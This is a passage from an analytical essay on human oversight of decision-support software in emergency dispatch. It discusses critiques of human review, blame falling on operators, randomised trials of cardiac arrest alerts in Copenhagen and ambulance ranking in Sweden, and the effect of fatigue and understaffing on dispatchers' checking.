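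Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. An agency can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by adding somebody who clicks "accept". Discretion requires more of the person, but people often use it badly. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges made a different mistake by regularly departing from the advice of risk-assessment tools, often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" involvement.

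Judges have more time than call takers, and they may detain people for reasons that have little to do with software. But the two cases together make it hard to claim that a right to override is enough to improve decisions. Green adds that explanations, a popular remedy, sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

His second objection is that promising a human will make the final decision eases officials' worries about inaccurate or inflexible software before anyone uses it, although the software hasn't changed. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for classifying job seekers, but when people criticised it, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one sentence on the ground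 that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score isn't worth having if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

The European Commission's draft exemption for grid outage warnings has a similar weakness. It rests partly on the operator's freedom to choose a response, but nobody has to show that operators respond well to such warnings or notice when one fails to appear.

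### Who takes the blame

Suppose one of the 2.4 errors that get past the dispatcher puts a man with a ruptured artery at the bottom of the queue, and he dies. The log records the dispatcher's name and the second at which she accepted the recommendation, but not that checking every recommendation that night would have taken 112 minutes.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this situation after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

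Elish's main examples are well-known accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. A presidential commission later described systemic problems, including a badly designed control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, and hardly ever the designer's or the manager's.

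Certification can produce the same result without anyone intending it. An aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself then causes a crash, as Elish argues happened with Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the certified equipment has done what it should and only the pilot can have failed. A supplier of dispatch software could similarly argue that its program proposed a priority and displayed a button for changing it, which the dispatcher didn't press.

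Green describes officials doing almost exactly this. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed," though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked more, but the chief had chosen to give them the system.

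Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely immediately after a highly publicised accident. She chose a few striking cases and studied how the press and official reports treated them, so her article shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does. She also writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, though public blame alone may be bad enough for a dispatcher.

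People who want oversight to work share some of this concern. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

### Proof before deployment

Green would make agencies earn the right to rely on human oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. Some uses he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

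- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Finding the quickest route to an address probably belongs in the first group. Choosing which of two patients gets the only free ambulance requires much more discretion, so even a trustworthy ranking tool would have to be shown to help.

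Green assumes that oversight does not work until somebody shows that it does. The evidence would come from experiments that test people and software together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, before the agency adopts anything. San Diego and Sparks spent months testing their non-emergency assistants, which is more than most policies require. Green would also want to know how many of an assistant's mistakes the staff noticed.

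In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and wait for the public or an elected body to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. Under such a rule, Seattle's fire department would have had to tell the public before using AI to analyse 911 calls. Leaders who deployed a tool without evidence that staff could oversee it would also lose the right to blame staff for oversight failures, although Green would not make staff immune.

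Bainbridge similarly concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Elish makes the narrower proposal of rethinking certification to cover how people and machines interact.

Green's test would be hard for a small centre to run. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a centre needs 5,000 of them to observe 100 natural errors, or about 33 of the shifts described above. A centre with two positions can hardly spare anyone for such a trial, so a state agency or professional association would probably have to run it for many centres at once. Delaying a tool that would have helped callers can also harm them. Green answers that an agency can refuse one algorithm and still make other changes, which is true but doesn't help callers who are waiting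 now.

### What a weak check is still worth

The dispatcher who misses 2.4 errors a shift still catches 0.63 on average, or about 113 over 180 shifts, so her approval is more than a formality for the people on those calls. She can catch more by choosing what to check. If one of the three errors in a shift gives a low priority to a patient with chest pain, checking every such case raises her chance of catching it from 21% to 70%. This works only for errors that look suspicious, so it would not have helped the man with the aching jaw.

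Some evidence from practice is also more encouraging than Green's general conclusion. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Busy people do not always defer to the machine, either. Bainbridge quoted a 1972 observation that operators let a computer make most of the assignments when work was light and overrode it much more often when work was heavy, although those overrides were not necessarily correct.

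That difference matters a great deal when errors are rare. Of the 45 recommendations that the dispatcher checks, about 44 are right. If she rejects even one of those, she adds more errors than the 0.63 she removes. Counting errors this way may still mislead, because an unnecessary ambulance usually does less harm than a missed cardiac arrest, unless it was the last ambulance available in the district.

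Removing her would prevent her mistaken overrides, but it would let all three of the software's errors through. It would also leave nobody to ask about the boiler in the carbon monoxide call. Green rejects this option for high-stakes decisions that need discretion. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved for reasons other than efficiency, for example because some tasks are too expensive to automate or the public will not accept a high-risk system without a human. Even on the grid, where relays disconnect a damaged line automatically, somebody has to decide what to do about the other line, and will do it better with recent practice.

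## The view that ignoring good machine advice does more harm

Some people worry that software is sometimes right more often than the people overseeing it, so that patients suffer when staff reject its advice. Critics of human approval worry mainly that people accept too much. Laboratory experiments have found many cases of this, but in two randomised trials in working dispatch centres, staff left useful advice unused. In Copenhagen, alerts about cardiac arrest barely changed what dispatchers did. In two Swedish regions, dispatchers followed a risk ranking about four times in five, and by the trial's own measure they would have done better to follow it every time.

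### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A person in cardiac arrest cannot phone for help, so the dispatcher must rely on a bystander's description. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, had been missing about a quarter of arrests, and each dispatcher encountered only 10 to 20 arrests a year.

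The centre worked with a start-up company on software that transcribes the conversation and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest goes up. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it goes up again and crosses the threshold for an alert. The developers made the software ignore background noise, even though some sounds are good signs of an arrest. Passing buses and scraping chairs resembled a dying person's gasps and caused too many false alerts.

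Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever it suspected an arrest, a random number generator determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or was stored without being shown. The researchers then removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already begun resuscitation, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

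Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The alerts did not save time either, as recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

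The software performed as well on live calls as it had on recordings. Because its servers were too small, it processed only three-quarters of the centre's calls, but those included 1,110 arrests. It flagged 85.0% of them, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Dispatchers recognised a larger share in the trial because it counted only arrests that the software had flagged, which were also easier for people to recognise. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers and software missed the same patients, but the software missed fewer of them.

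This overlap limited what the trial could find. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, and the planned sample size was based on a difference of 10. A rough interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better. Dispatchers clearly did not act on every alert, but the results do not rule out a modest benefit.

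Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had treated every flagged call as one. The alert was hidden from the dispatcher in 32 of those calls, so dispatchers had correct advice on the screen and did not act on it in only the other 22.

### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, mostly because cardiac arrests are rare. The table applies the trial's rates to 10,000 calls, of which about 66 would involve a cardiac arrest.

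| Per 10,000 calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 56 | 51 |
| Arrests missed | 10 | 15 |
| Other calls taken for arrests | 258 | 40 |
| Share of suspicions that were right | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software wrongly flagged 2.6% of calls that were not cardiac arrests, but there were about 150 such calls for every arrest, so it raised about four false alerts per arrest. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more patients. According to Zicari and colleagues, the designers put sensitivity first because they thought a missed arrest was far worse than a false alert, but they also tried to keep false alerts few enough that dispatchers would still believe the alerts.

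The software's 4,283 false alerts, visible and hidden, were often plausible. In almost two-thirds of these calls, dispatchers sent the full cardiac arrest response, presumably because the patient sounded gravely ill. In the other 1,519, they sent a lesser response. Adding the 54 unrecognised arrests gives roughly 1,570 calls in which the software suspected an arrest and the dispatcher did not act as if there was one. Dispatchers were right in about 97% of these calls.

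She would have learned much the same from her own experience. The centre had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw around 40 alerts in sixteen months, and about 33 of those were false. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite a visible alert, about one for every three dispatchers. Most of them therefore never made this mistake during the trial, and one who did might not have heard what happened to the patient.

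Yet a dispatcher can be right 97% of the time and still be following the worse policy. Obeying every alert would have led to 1,519 more full responses, about 28 for each of the 54 additional arrests recognised, and increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That may be justified when crews are free, but not when every crew is busy. Recognising 54 more arrests would also have saved fewer than 54 lives, because fewer than one in ten people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

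Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. She thinks it plausible that poor communication, too little training, a lack of trust, and false alerts that might draw ambulances away from other patients contributed. The trial did not vary the rate of false alerts, so it cannot show how much more often dispatchers would have acted if half the alerts had been right.

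Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, also suspect that the false alerts were partly to blame, and add that the software gave no reason or level of confidence. A dispatcher who saw the alert couldn't tell whether the software had picked up a phrase she had missed or had only reacted to the word "unconscious", which she had already asked about. She was also still responsible for the decision, and probably legally liable for it.

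The procedure for checking an alert may have made things worse. The centre told dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. But people in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, and a bystander can mistake this for normal breathing. A caller who gave the wrong answer the first time could easily give it again, and the dispatcher would then have another reason to dismiss a correct alert.

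Dispatchers received fairly little preparation. The lead researcher presented the system in hour-long sessions at four staff meetings, then ran a one-month pilot so that most dispatchers would see an alert before the trial began. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have provided more education. They also wanted a model with fewer false alerts, which seems at least as important. Most alerts had turned out to be false, so dispatchers trained to trust every alert would have had to disregard their own experience.

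Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's authors, go much further. They suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision, and that the best approach is probably to follow the system in most cases and watch only for gross errors. The figures support a narrower rule of sending the full response whenever either the dispatcher or the software suspects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers would still catch arrests that the software misses. For instance, a dispatcher may understand a caller who speaks English or German, while the software's language model was trained only on Danish.

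Under such a rule, the centre, not the dispatcher, would have decided to accept the 28 unnecessary trips, so it could hardly blame her for any of them. Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, shortly before the trial was published, but left dispatchers free to ignore the alerts.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

In the second trial, dispatchers had to choose which patient to send an ambulance to first when one became free while two or more patients were waiting. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report the trial, called MADLAD, in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. It ran in Uppsala from February 2021 and in neighbouring Västmanland from June 2024, and ended at both sites in December 2024. Each centre had two or three nurses answering calls and one dispatcher assigning ambulances.

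The trial covered adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance, but not urgently. Suppose an elderly man with a fever and a younger woman with back pain are both waiting. The dispatcher selects their names and presses a button. A server calculates a risk score for each patient and randomly assigns the case to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marks the patient with the higher score, in red if the ranking is fairly certain and in orange if it is not. In the other, the screen shows no ranking. In both groups, the dispatcher talks to the nurses who took the calls and then sends the ambulance to whichever patient they think needs it more.

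The score came from a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees. It used more than 2,000 pieces of information, mostly answers to the nurses' scripted questions and words from their typed notes. From these it estimated the chance of four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the crew first examined the patient;
- a journey to hospital with lights and sirens;
- treatment by the crew, or a call ahead to the hospital;
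- admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days.

The researchers combined the four estimates in the ratio 4:2:1:1, so abnormal first findings counted most.

They judged the decisions by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). It gives points for abnormal vital signs such as a fast pulse, a high temperature or reduced consciousness, and a higher total means a sicker patient. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score, when later measured, was the highest or tied for the highest.

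The main analysis covered 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients. Staff who could see the ranking chose correctly in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% for staff who could not. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the ranking (95% interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect). The table compares these results with three that Spangler and colleagues obtained by simulation or by reanalysing the data.

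| Who chose the first patient | Correct choices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% | Simulation |
| Staff, with the ranking hidden | 62.5% | Trial |
| Staff, with the ranking shown | 68.3% | Trial |
| The software when its confidence was high, otherwise staff who could see the ranking | 71.8% | Later estimate |
| The software every time | 72.2% | Later estimate |

Trained nurses and dispatchers beat random choice by less than seven points without the ranking and by about 13 points with it. Spangler and colleagues suggest that the margin without the ranking may have been small because judging patients by telephone is very hard, or because NEWS does not match what these patients needed from an ambulance.

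The ranking may also have made them quicker. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the ranking and 202 seconds without it. The comparison was unplanned, and there is no record of what people said to each other during that time. The marker may have ended unproductive arguments or some useful ones.

### What the overrides cost

When the ranking was hidden, staff chose the software's preferred patient in 54.0% of situations. Random choices would have matched the software a little under half the time, since each situation involved slightly more than two patients on average, so staff judgments differed considerably from the software's rankings. When staff could see the ranking, they chose the preferred patient in 80.9% of situations. Seeing it therefore seems to have changed about 27 decisions in every 100, for a net gain of about six correct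 ones.

Staff still overrode the ranking in roughly 126 of the 660 situations where they saw it. If they had followed it every time, they would have made about 26 more correct choices. Some overrides undoubtedly sent the ambulance to a sicker patient, but more sent it to a less sick one.

Like the hypothetical dispatcher with her 45 checks, the Swedish staff had to pick out the wrong recommendations, and they could not do so reliably enough. The marker's colour showed the software's confidence, which was a good clue. The software's preferred patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but staff followed the ranking almost equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%).

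A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that staff chose correctly about 67% of the time in low-confidence situations, almost exactly as often as the software would have. In high-confidence situations they chose correctly about 70% of the time, well below the software's 78.5%. Nearly all the harm therefore came from overriding the recommendations that the screen had marked as most reliable.

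That explains why the mixed arrangement in the table does so well. If the software decides only when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to people, accuracy falls only slightly, from 72.2% to 71.8%, and people still make more than half of the decisions. This does not show that staff could have managed those decisions without help, because they could see the orange marker and followed it four times in five.

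Dispatchers' compliance with the ranking did not change significantly over nearly four years. The researchers found no clear sign that staff had come to follow it out of routine or had lost faith in it. The dispatchers also did not seem to learn from the ranking, since their choices without it did not improve as the trial went on.

### How firm the Swedish result is

The main result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047). The researchers calculated that they needed about 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. There is no sign that they stopped because the results looked good, but chance has a larger effect in a smaller sample.

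Some patients also had no recorded vital signs. The researchers imputed the missing values by drawing plausible ones at random from a statistical model, and repeated the process ten times. Spangler and colleagues admit that changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts this process, can move the result from significant to non-significant. The estimated size of the effect is more informative than whether it reached significance.

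The estimate for full compliance looks much firmer, with odds 1.56 times those of the control group and an interval from 1.21 to 2.00. But the researchers added the analyses of full compliance and the mixed arrangement after planning the trial. Both estimate what would have happened if staff had behaved differently, using the same patients and imputed values as the main result.

Some dispatchers also seem to have tried to get round the randomisation by repeating comparisons in the hope of seeing the ranking, which suggests that they did not distrust it. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another one with the same patients before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the group with no ranking, more than chance would readily explain. The server was set up to give the same answer if anyone repeated a comparison, but adding another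 patient could bypass this.

Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, and Spangler and colleagues think serious bias is unlikely. It is unknown why dispatchers tried again. If they did so mainly when a choice was hard, the control group would have lost some of its hardest situations, and the trial would have understated the benefit. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial one level lower, at "some concerns".

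A more basic problem is how the trial measured errors. If the woman waiting had a broken hip instead of back pain, and had been lying on her kitchen floor for two hours, her vital signs might still be close to normal. If the nurse heard her crying and sent the ambulance to her before the man with a mild fever, that would count as an error in the trial, though many people would call it good nursing. The software tended to favour patients with fever or breathing problems more than the staff did, and those conditions show up in vital signs.

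Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS partly to avoid giving either side an unfair advantage, since the software was not trained to predict it. But they had also set the 4:2:1:1 weights so that the combined score would behave like NEWS, which may have given the software some advantage. Staff with the ranking also did better on a second measure, based on what later happened to the patients (69.6% correct against 63.0%). This is reassuring about the trial's consistency, but it doesn't help with the case of the woman on the floor, because the software was trained to predict the outcomes in that measure.

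Finally, the trial left out many situations where a person would have the best reasons to override. Dispatchers were not supposed to include patients if distance affected the choice, if one of them was outdoors and getting cold, or if a nurse was already at the scene. The finding that overrides lowered accuracy therefore applies to purely medical comparisons between patients already judged not to be urgent, and not to cases where a dispatcher rejects a recommendation because she knows a bridge has closed.

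### How good the advice has to be

Staff in Sweden followed most of the advice they saw, while those in Copenhagen acted much as they would have without it. The quality of the advice may account for some of the difference. The Swedish ranking picked the sickest patient about 72% of the time, whereas more than four in five Copenhagen alerts were false. The Swedish dispatchers had also asked for the ranking when they had to choose. Staff in Copenhagen received alerts they had not requested in the middle of a conversation, and acting on one could mean sending more vehicles. But the trials measured different behaviour in different jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

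The case against overriding also depends on the software being more accurate than the people it advises, and not all dispatch software is. Lee and colleagues describe a Taiwanese model for recognising severe road injuries that was right in 75.0% of cases, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. A model in Singapore sorted patients by urgency more accurately than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%), but it underestimated the urgency in 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the specialists, so a dispatcher who always followed it would leave a larger number of seriously ill people waiting.

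Most such figures come from old records. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published from January 2021 to early August 2026 and found 18, of which 11 developed a model and tested it on past data. None of the 11 tested its model on independent data from elsewhere, so a centre that bought one of these products could not know whether its staff should defer to it. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials were the only randomised ones in the review.

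The review omits at least two studies of stroke-recognition software, neither of which is a randomised trial. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed past Norwegian calls and made an exploratory evaluation of a decision-support model. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from Copenhagen.

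The Copenhagen stroke model found more strokes than call handlers did and was right more often when it flagged one, whereas the cardiac arrest software had gained sensitivity but produced many more false alerts. According to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*, the model found 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call handlers, and 24.9% of the calls it flagged were strokes, compared with 17.1% of those they flagged. On those figures, a call handler would have good reason to take its alerts seriously. But about three in four would still be false, and nobody has yet tested in a live trial whether call handlers would act on them.

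## The view that fatigue and understaffing decide whether anyone checks

Even a dispatcher who knows when to distrust the software may not check it if she has been awake for twenty hours and has four calls waiting. Fatigue researchers, accident investigators and psychologists who study work design have made versions of this argument. Checking takes alertness and spare time, and employers largely control both through staffing, shift length and workload.

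In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a job that someone has to do for hours on end. They adopt four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, one of which is that overseers are in control of themselves. They give being tired or drunk as examples of failing this condition. They also use the SMART model of work design, in which good work is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

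In workshops designed to show what oversight feels like, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and did not measure fatigue, but even rested volunteers with no calls to answer disliked the job after one short session.

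Accident investigators have sometimes traced an exhausted worker's mistake to the employer. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the 1989 grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez partly on the third mate's fatigue and excessive workload, and partly on the shipping company's failure to provide a rested and sufficient crew. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* cites the Chernobyl meltdown and the Challenger explosion as other accidents in which investigators found that sleep-deprived people played a role. These cases show that tired people make grave mistakes, but none of the accidents depended on somebody approving a software recommendation.

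### Four causes of fatigue

Suppose it is 4 a.m. and a dispatcher is in the tenth hour of a twelve-hour shift. She slept for five hours before work, and alerts are arriving faster than she can read them. Each of these four causes of fatigue could interfere with her checking in a different way.

Losing sleep makes lapses in attention more likely. On a test of alertness, police recruits had a 56.5% chance of at least one lapse after six hours of sleep and a 43% chance after ten, according to research cited in *Sleep Quality and Mental Disorder Symptoms among Canadian Public Safety Personnel*. A dispatcher whose attention lapses for a second may miss a caller's remark that contradicts the software.

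Time of day matters even to someone who has slept well, because the body clock lowers alertness in the early morning. In *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration*, researchers texted 388 American ambulance and fire clinicians during 4,573 shifts to ask how they felt. Fatigue, sleepiness and difficulty concentrating were worst at 3 or 4 a.m. during 24-hour shifts. But by then the clinicians had usually been at work for most of a day and had slept little, so the body clock was only one likely cause.

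Long hours can tire even a person who started the day rested. Research in several industries has linked overtime to lower alertness and worse performance on tasks that require watching for rare events. A dispatcher who opens the map for every doubtful address at noon may do so for only half of them by ten at night, because each check feels like more effort.

**Alarm load** affects people who are wide awake. If a grid disturbance sets off 60 alarms in ten minutes and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them uses up the full ten minutes. The operator has no time left to ask whether the software has grouped them correctly. (Alarms can also mislead people who have plenty of time, as they did for 17 hours during the 2010 pipeline spill at Marshall, Michigan.)

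The remedies also differ. A nap helps with lost sleep but does nothing about the alarms. Hiring can reduce overtime and workload, but someone still has to work at 4 a.m.

### Vacancies, overtime and sleep

Maryland's 24 main 911 centres had 185 vacancies among 1,280 authorised posts (14.5%) on 1 August 2025, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *9-1-1 Specialist Recruitment and Retention Workgroup Final Report* (2025). When too few people are available for the next shift, a centre may order those already at work to stay. One centre reported that such shifts could last up to 18 hours. When burnout makes people leave, their colleagues have to work more overtime, and some of those colleagues then burn out and leave too.

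Maryland's centres cited the work environment or culture (18 of 24), schedules (15) and burnout (14) as reasons staff left at least twice as often as pay (7). Almost 30% of the state's 911 specialists had been in the job less than two years. Bainbridge worried about operators who had never learned to work without automation, and a centre with high turnover will have many of them. Its experienced staff will also spend part of their shifts training recruits.

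*America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (2023), published by IAED, an emergency dispatch organisation, and NASNA, the association of state 911 administrators, reported a much higher national vacancy rate, averaging about 25% for 2019 to 2022, based on a survey of 774 centres. But this rate was the number of people who left each year divided by the number of authorised posts. A centre that lost a quarter of its staff and replaced them immediately would score 25% with hardly any vacancies. The figure therefore seems to measure turnover, and does not show that Maryland is better staffed than the rest of the country.

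In the survey, 70.7% of centres used mandatory overtime to cover gaps and 85.1% used voluntary overtime. One respondent wrote that their centre was almost always at minimum staffing and could not give employees the breaks they were due. Mandatory overtime may be worse for staff than voluntary overtime. Among 403 American and Canadian telecommunicators surveyed between 2013 and 2017, those who worked more mandatory overtime had more symptoms of stress, while hours of voluntary overtime made no clear difference.

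The most recent sleep figures come from APCO International's *Public Safety Telecommunicator Sleep & Health*, a survey that 2,627 American telecommunicators answered between February and June 2026. About 1,400 of them completed the detailed questions on sleep. They averaged 7.5 hours of sleep on workdays and 8.8 on days off, and 30% slept less than seven hours before work. On a screening questionnaire, 60% counted as fatigued. Among respondents, 43% worked twelve-hour shifts.

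The 7.5-hour average may overstate how long respondents slept, because the analysts calculated it from reported bedtimes and rising times, and the typical respondent took half an hour to fall asleep. The survey was also an open link that anybody in the profession could follow, and people with sleep problems had more reason to click on it. The share among all dispatchers could therefore be a good deal lower than the 60% found among respondents.

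*112 What's your emergency?* (Giaume, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) had less of this problem, because 109 of the 150 dispatchers at the Paris fire brigade's emergency call centre replied. Daytime sleepiness was possibly excessive in 39% of them and clearly excessive in another 10%. The centre has 24 dispatchers on duty for about 2,350 calls a day, or nearly 100 each. Almost all the respondents were men and former firefighters, and their average age was 32, whereas three-quarters of the American respondents were women and their average age was 43. Sleepiness was common in both groups despite these differences, which suggests that the work itself contributes to it. Neither survey covered how sleepy dispatchers respond to software recommendations.

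### An experiment after twenty hours awake

In an experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, published in 2011, tired people accepted less of what a machine proposed. The obvious prediction was that they would accept more, because checking takes effort and tired people have less energy for it.

The 32 participants were engineering students who had trained for more than four hours to supervise a simulated life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other values within limits by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then went off, and the student had to work out the cause and order the right repair, which took a minute. Meanwhile the student controlled the damaged part by hand. The student also had two lesser tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirming a communications link by clicking an icon whenever it appeared.

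Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault. The other half had one that also carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could measure exactly how much each student checked. They told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it.

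Each student did two sessions a week apart, one between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and one between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks. Students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three, where it correctly diagnosed six faults per block. Near the end of the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. This happened during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

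| Result | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time in a separate test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the necessary readings that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

At night the students were sleepier and slower, but they checked more and made fewer commission errors. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day had checked less and less as the session went on. On the critical fault, they opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the nine who caught the mistake opened all of them. Complacency explains the seven students' errors better than a tendency to dismiss contrary evidence, because on average they left more than a third of that evidence unopened.

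The extra care at night made the work more demanding for students and slowed their responses to the communications icon as the night went on, although they recorded carbon dioxide about as promptly as by day. With the more automated aid, students dealt with faults as fast at night as by day. But when the researchers took it away for the last block, these students struggled much more at night than they had by day. Students with the simpler aid did not have this extra difficulty. If a centre's software fails at 5 a.m., tired staff might therefore be least ready to cope if they had been using the most helpful tool.

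The researchers' explanation is that people who know they are impaired put more effort into the task they consider most important and let lesser tasks slip. Checking may also have helped the students stay awake, in which case the effect might occur only when the workload is fairly low.

The main result rests on one wrong diagnosis per person. If three more of the night group had followed it, the count would have been seven against four, a gap that chance could easily produce. The increase in checking was small but is better supported, because all 32 students contributed to it over many faults. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that tired people always accept more, but much weaker evidence that a tired overseer is safer.

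### Noticing that something has changed

Opening the right readings helps only if the operator then changes her mind. In the Washington State University study, 26 healthy adults saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They had to learn which numbers earned a pretend reward and which brought a loss. Half of them then went without sleep for 62 hours. Both groups began to learn the right responses before the researchers reversed the rules without warning. Rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived ones were still getting almost everything wrong after 40.

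The two experiments tested different skills. The Berlin students were able to compare each diagnosis with a list of readings even when tired. The Washington participants had to notice that something they had learned was no longer true. A dispatcher might need the second skill if an update caused a dependable ranking tool to start misjudging one kind of patient. Tired staff might check each case conscientiously and still take longer to realise that the tool had changed. However, this is an inference from a game with numbers, and very few dispatchers go 62 hours without sleep.

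*Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making* (2024) comes closer to ordinary working life, because both of its experiments tested people who had slept too little. Participants had to combine what they knew from experience with new evidence. In one experiment, short sleep made them rely less on both, though going without sleep entirely made no significant difference. In the other, which tested only short sleep, they relied less on the new evidence, especially in the morning.

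A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a grid operator knows that the software's diagnoses are right nine times in ten, so the odds in favour of today's diagnosis are 9 to 1. She then sees two independent readings, each four times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. Each reading divides the odds by four, which leaves them at 9 to 16. The diagnosis now has only a 36% chance of being right, so she should doubt it.

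If fatigue makes her treat each reading as only twice as likely, the odds end at 9 to 4, so she still gives the software a 69% chance of being right and carries on. But if fatigue also weakens her reliance on experience, so that she starts at 3 to 1, she ends at 3 to 4, or 43%, and doubts the diagnosis. Short sleep could therefore make her more attached to the software's answer or leave her judgement roughly where it should be, depending on which of the two experiments is the better guide.

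Participants' accuracy did not fall in either experiment, but *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025), a review, argues that overall scores can hide changes in how people decide. In its reanalysis of earlier data, sleep loss had made people less sensitive to how much each option was worth and more erratic in their choices. An erratic dispatcher might override good advice and then accept bad advice, with no change in her compliance rate.

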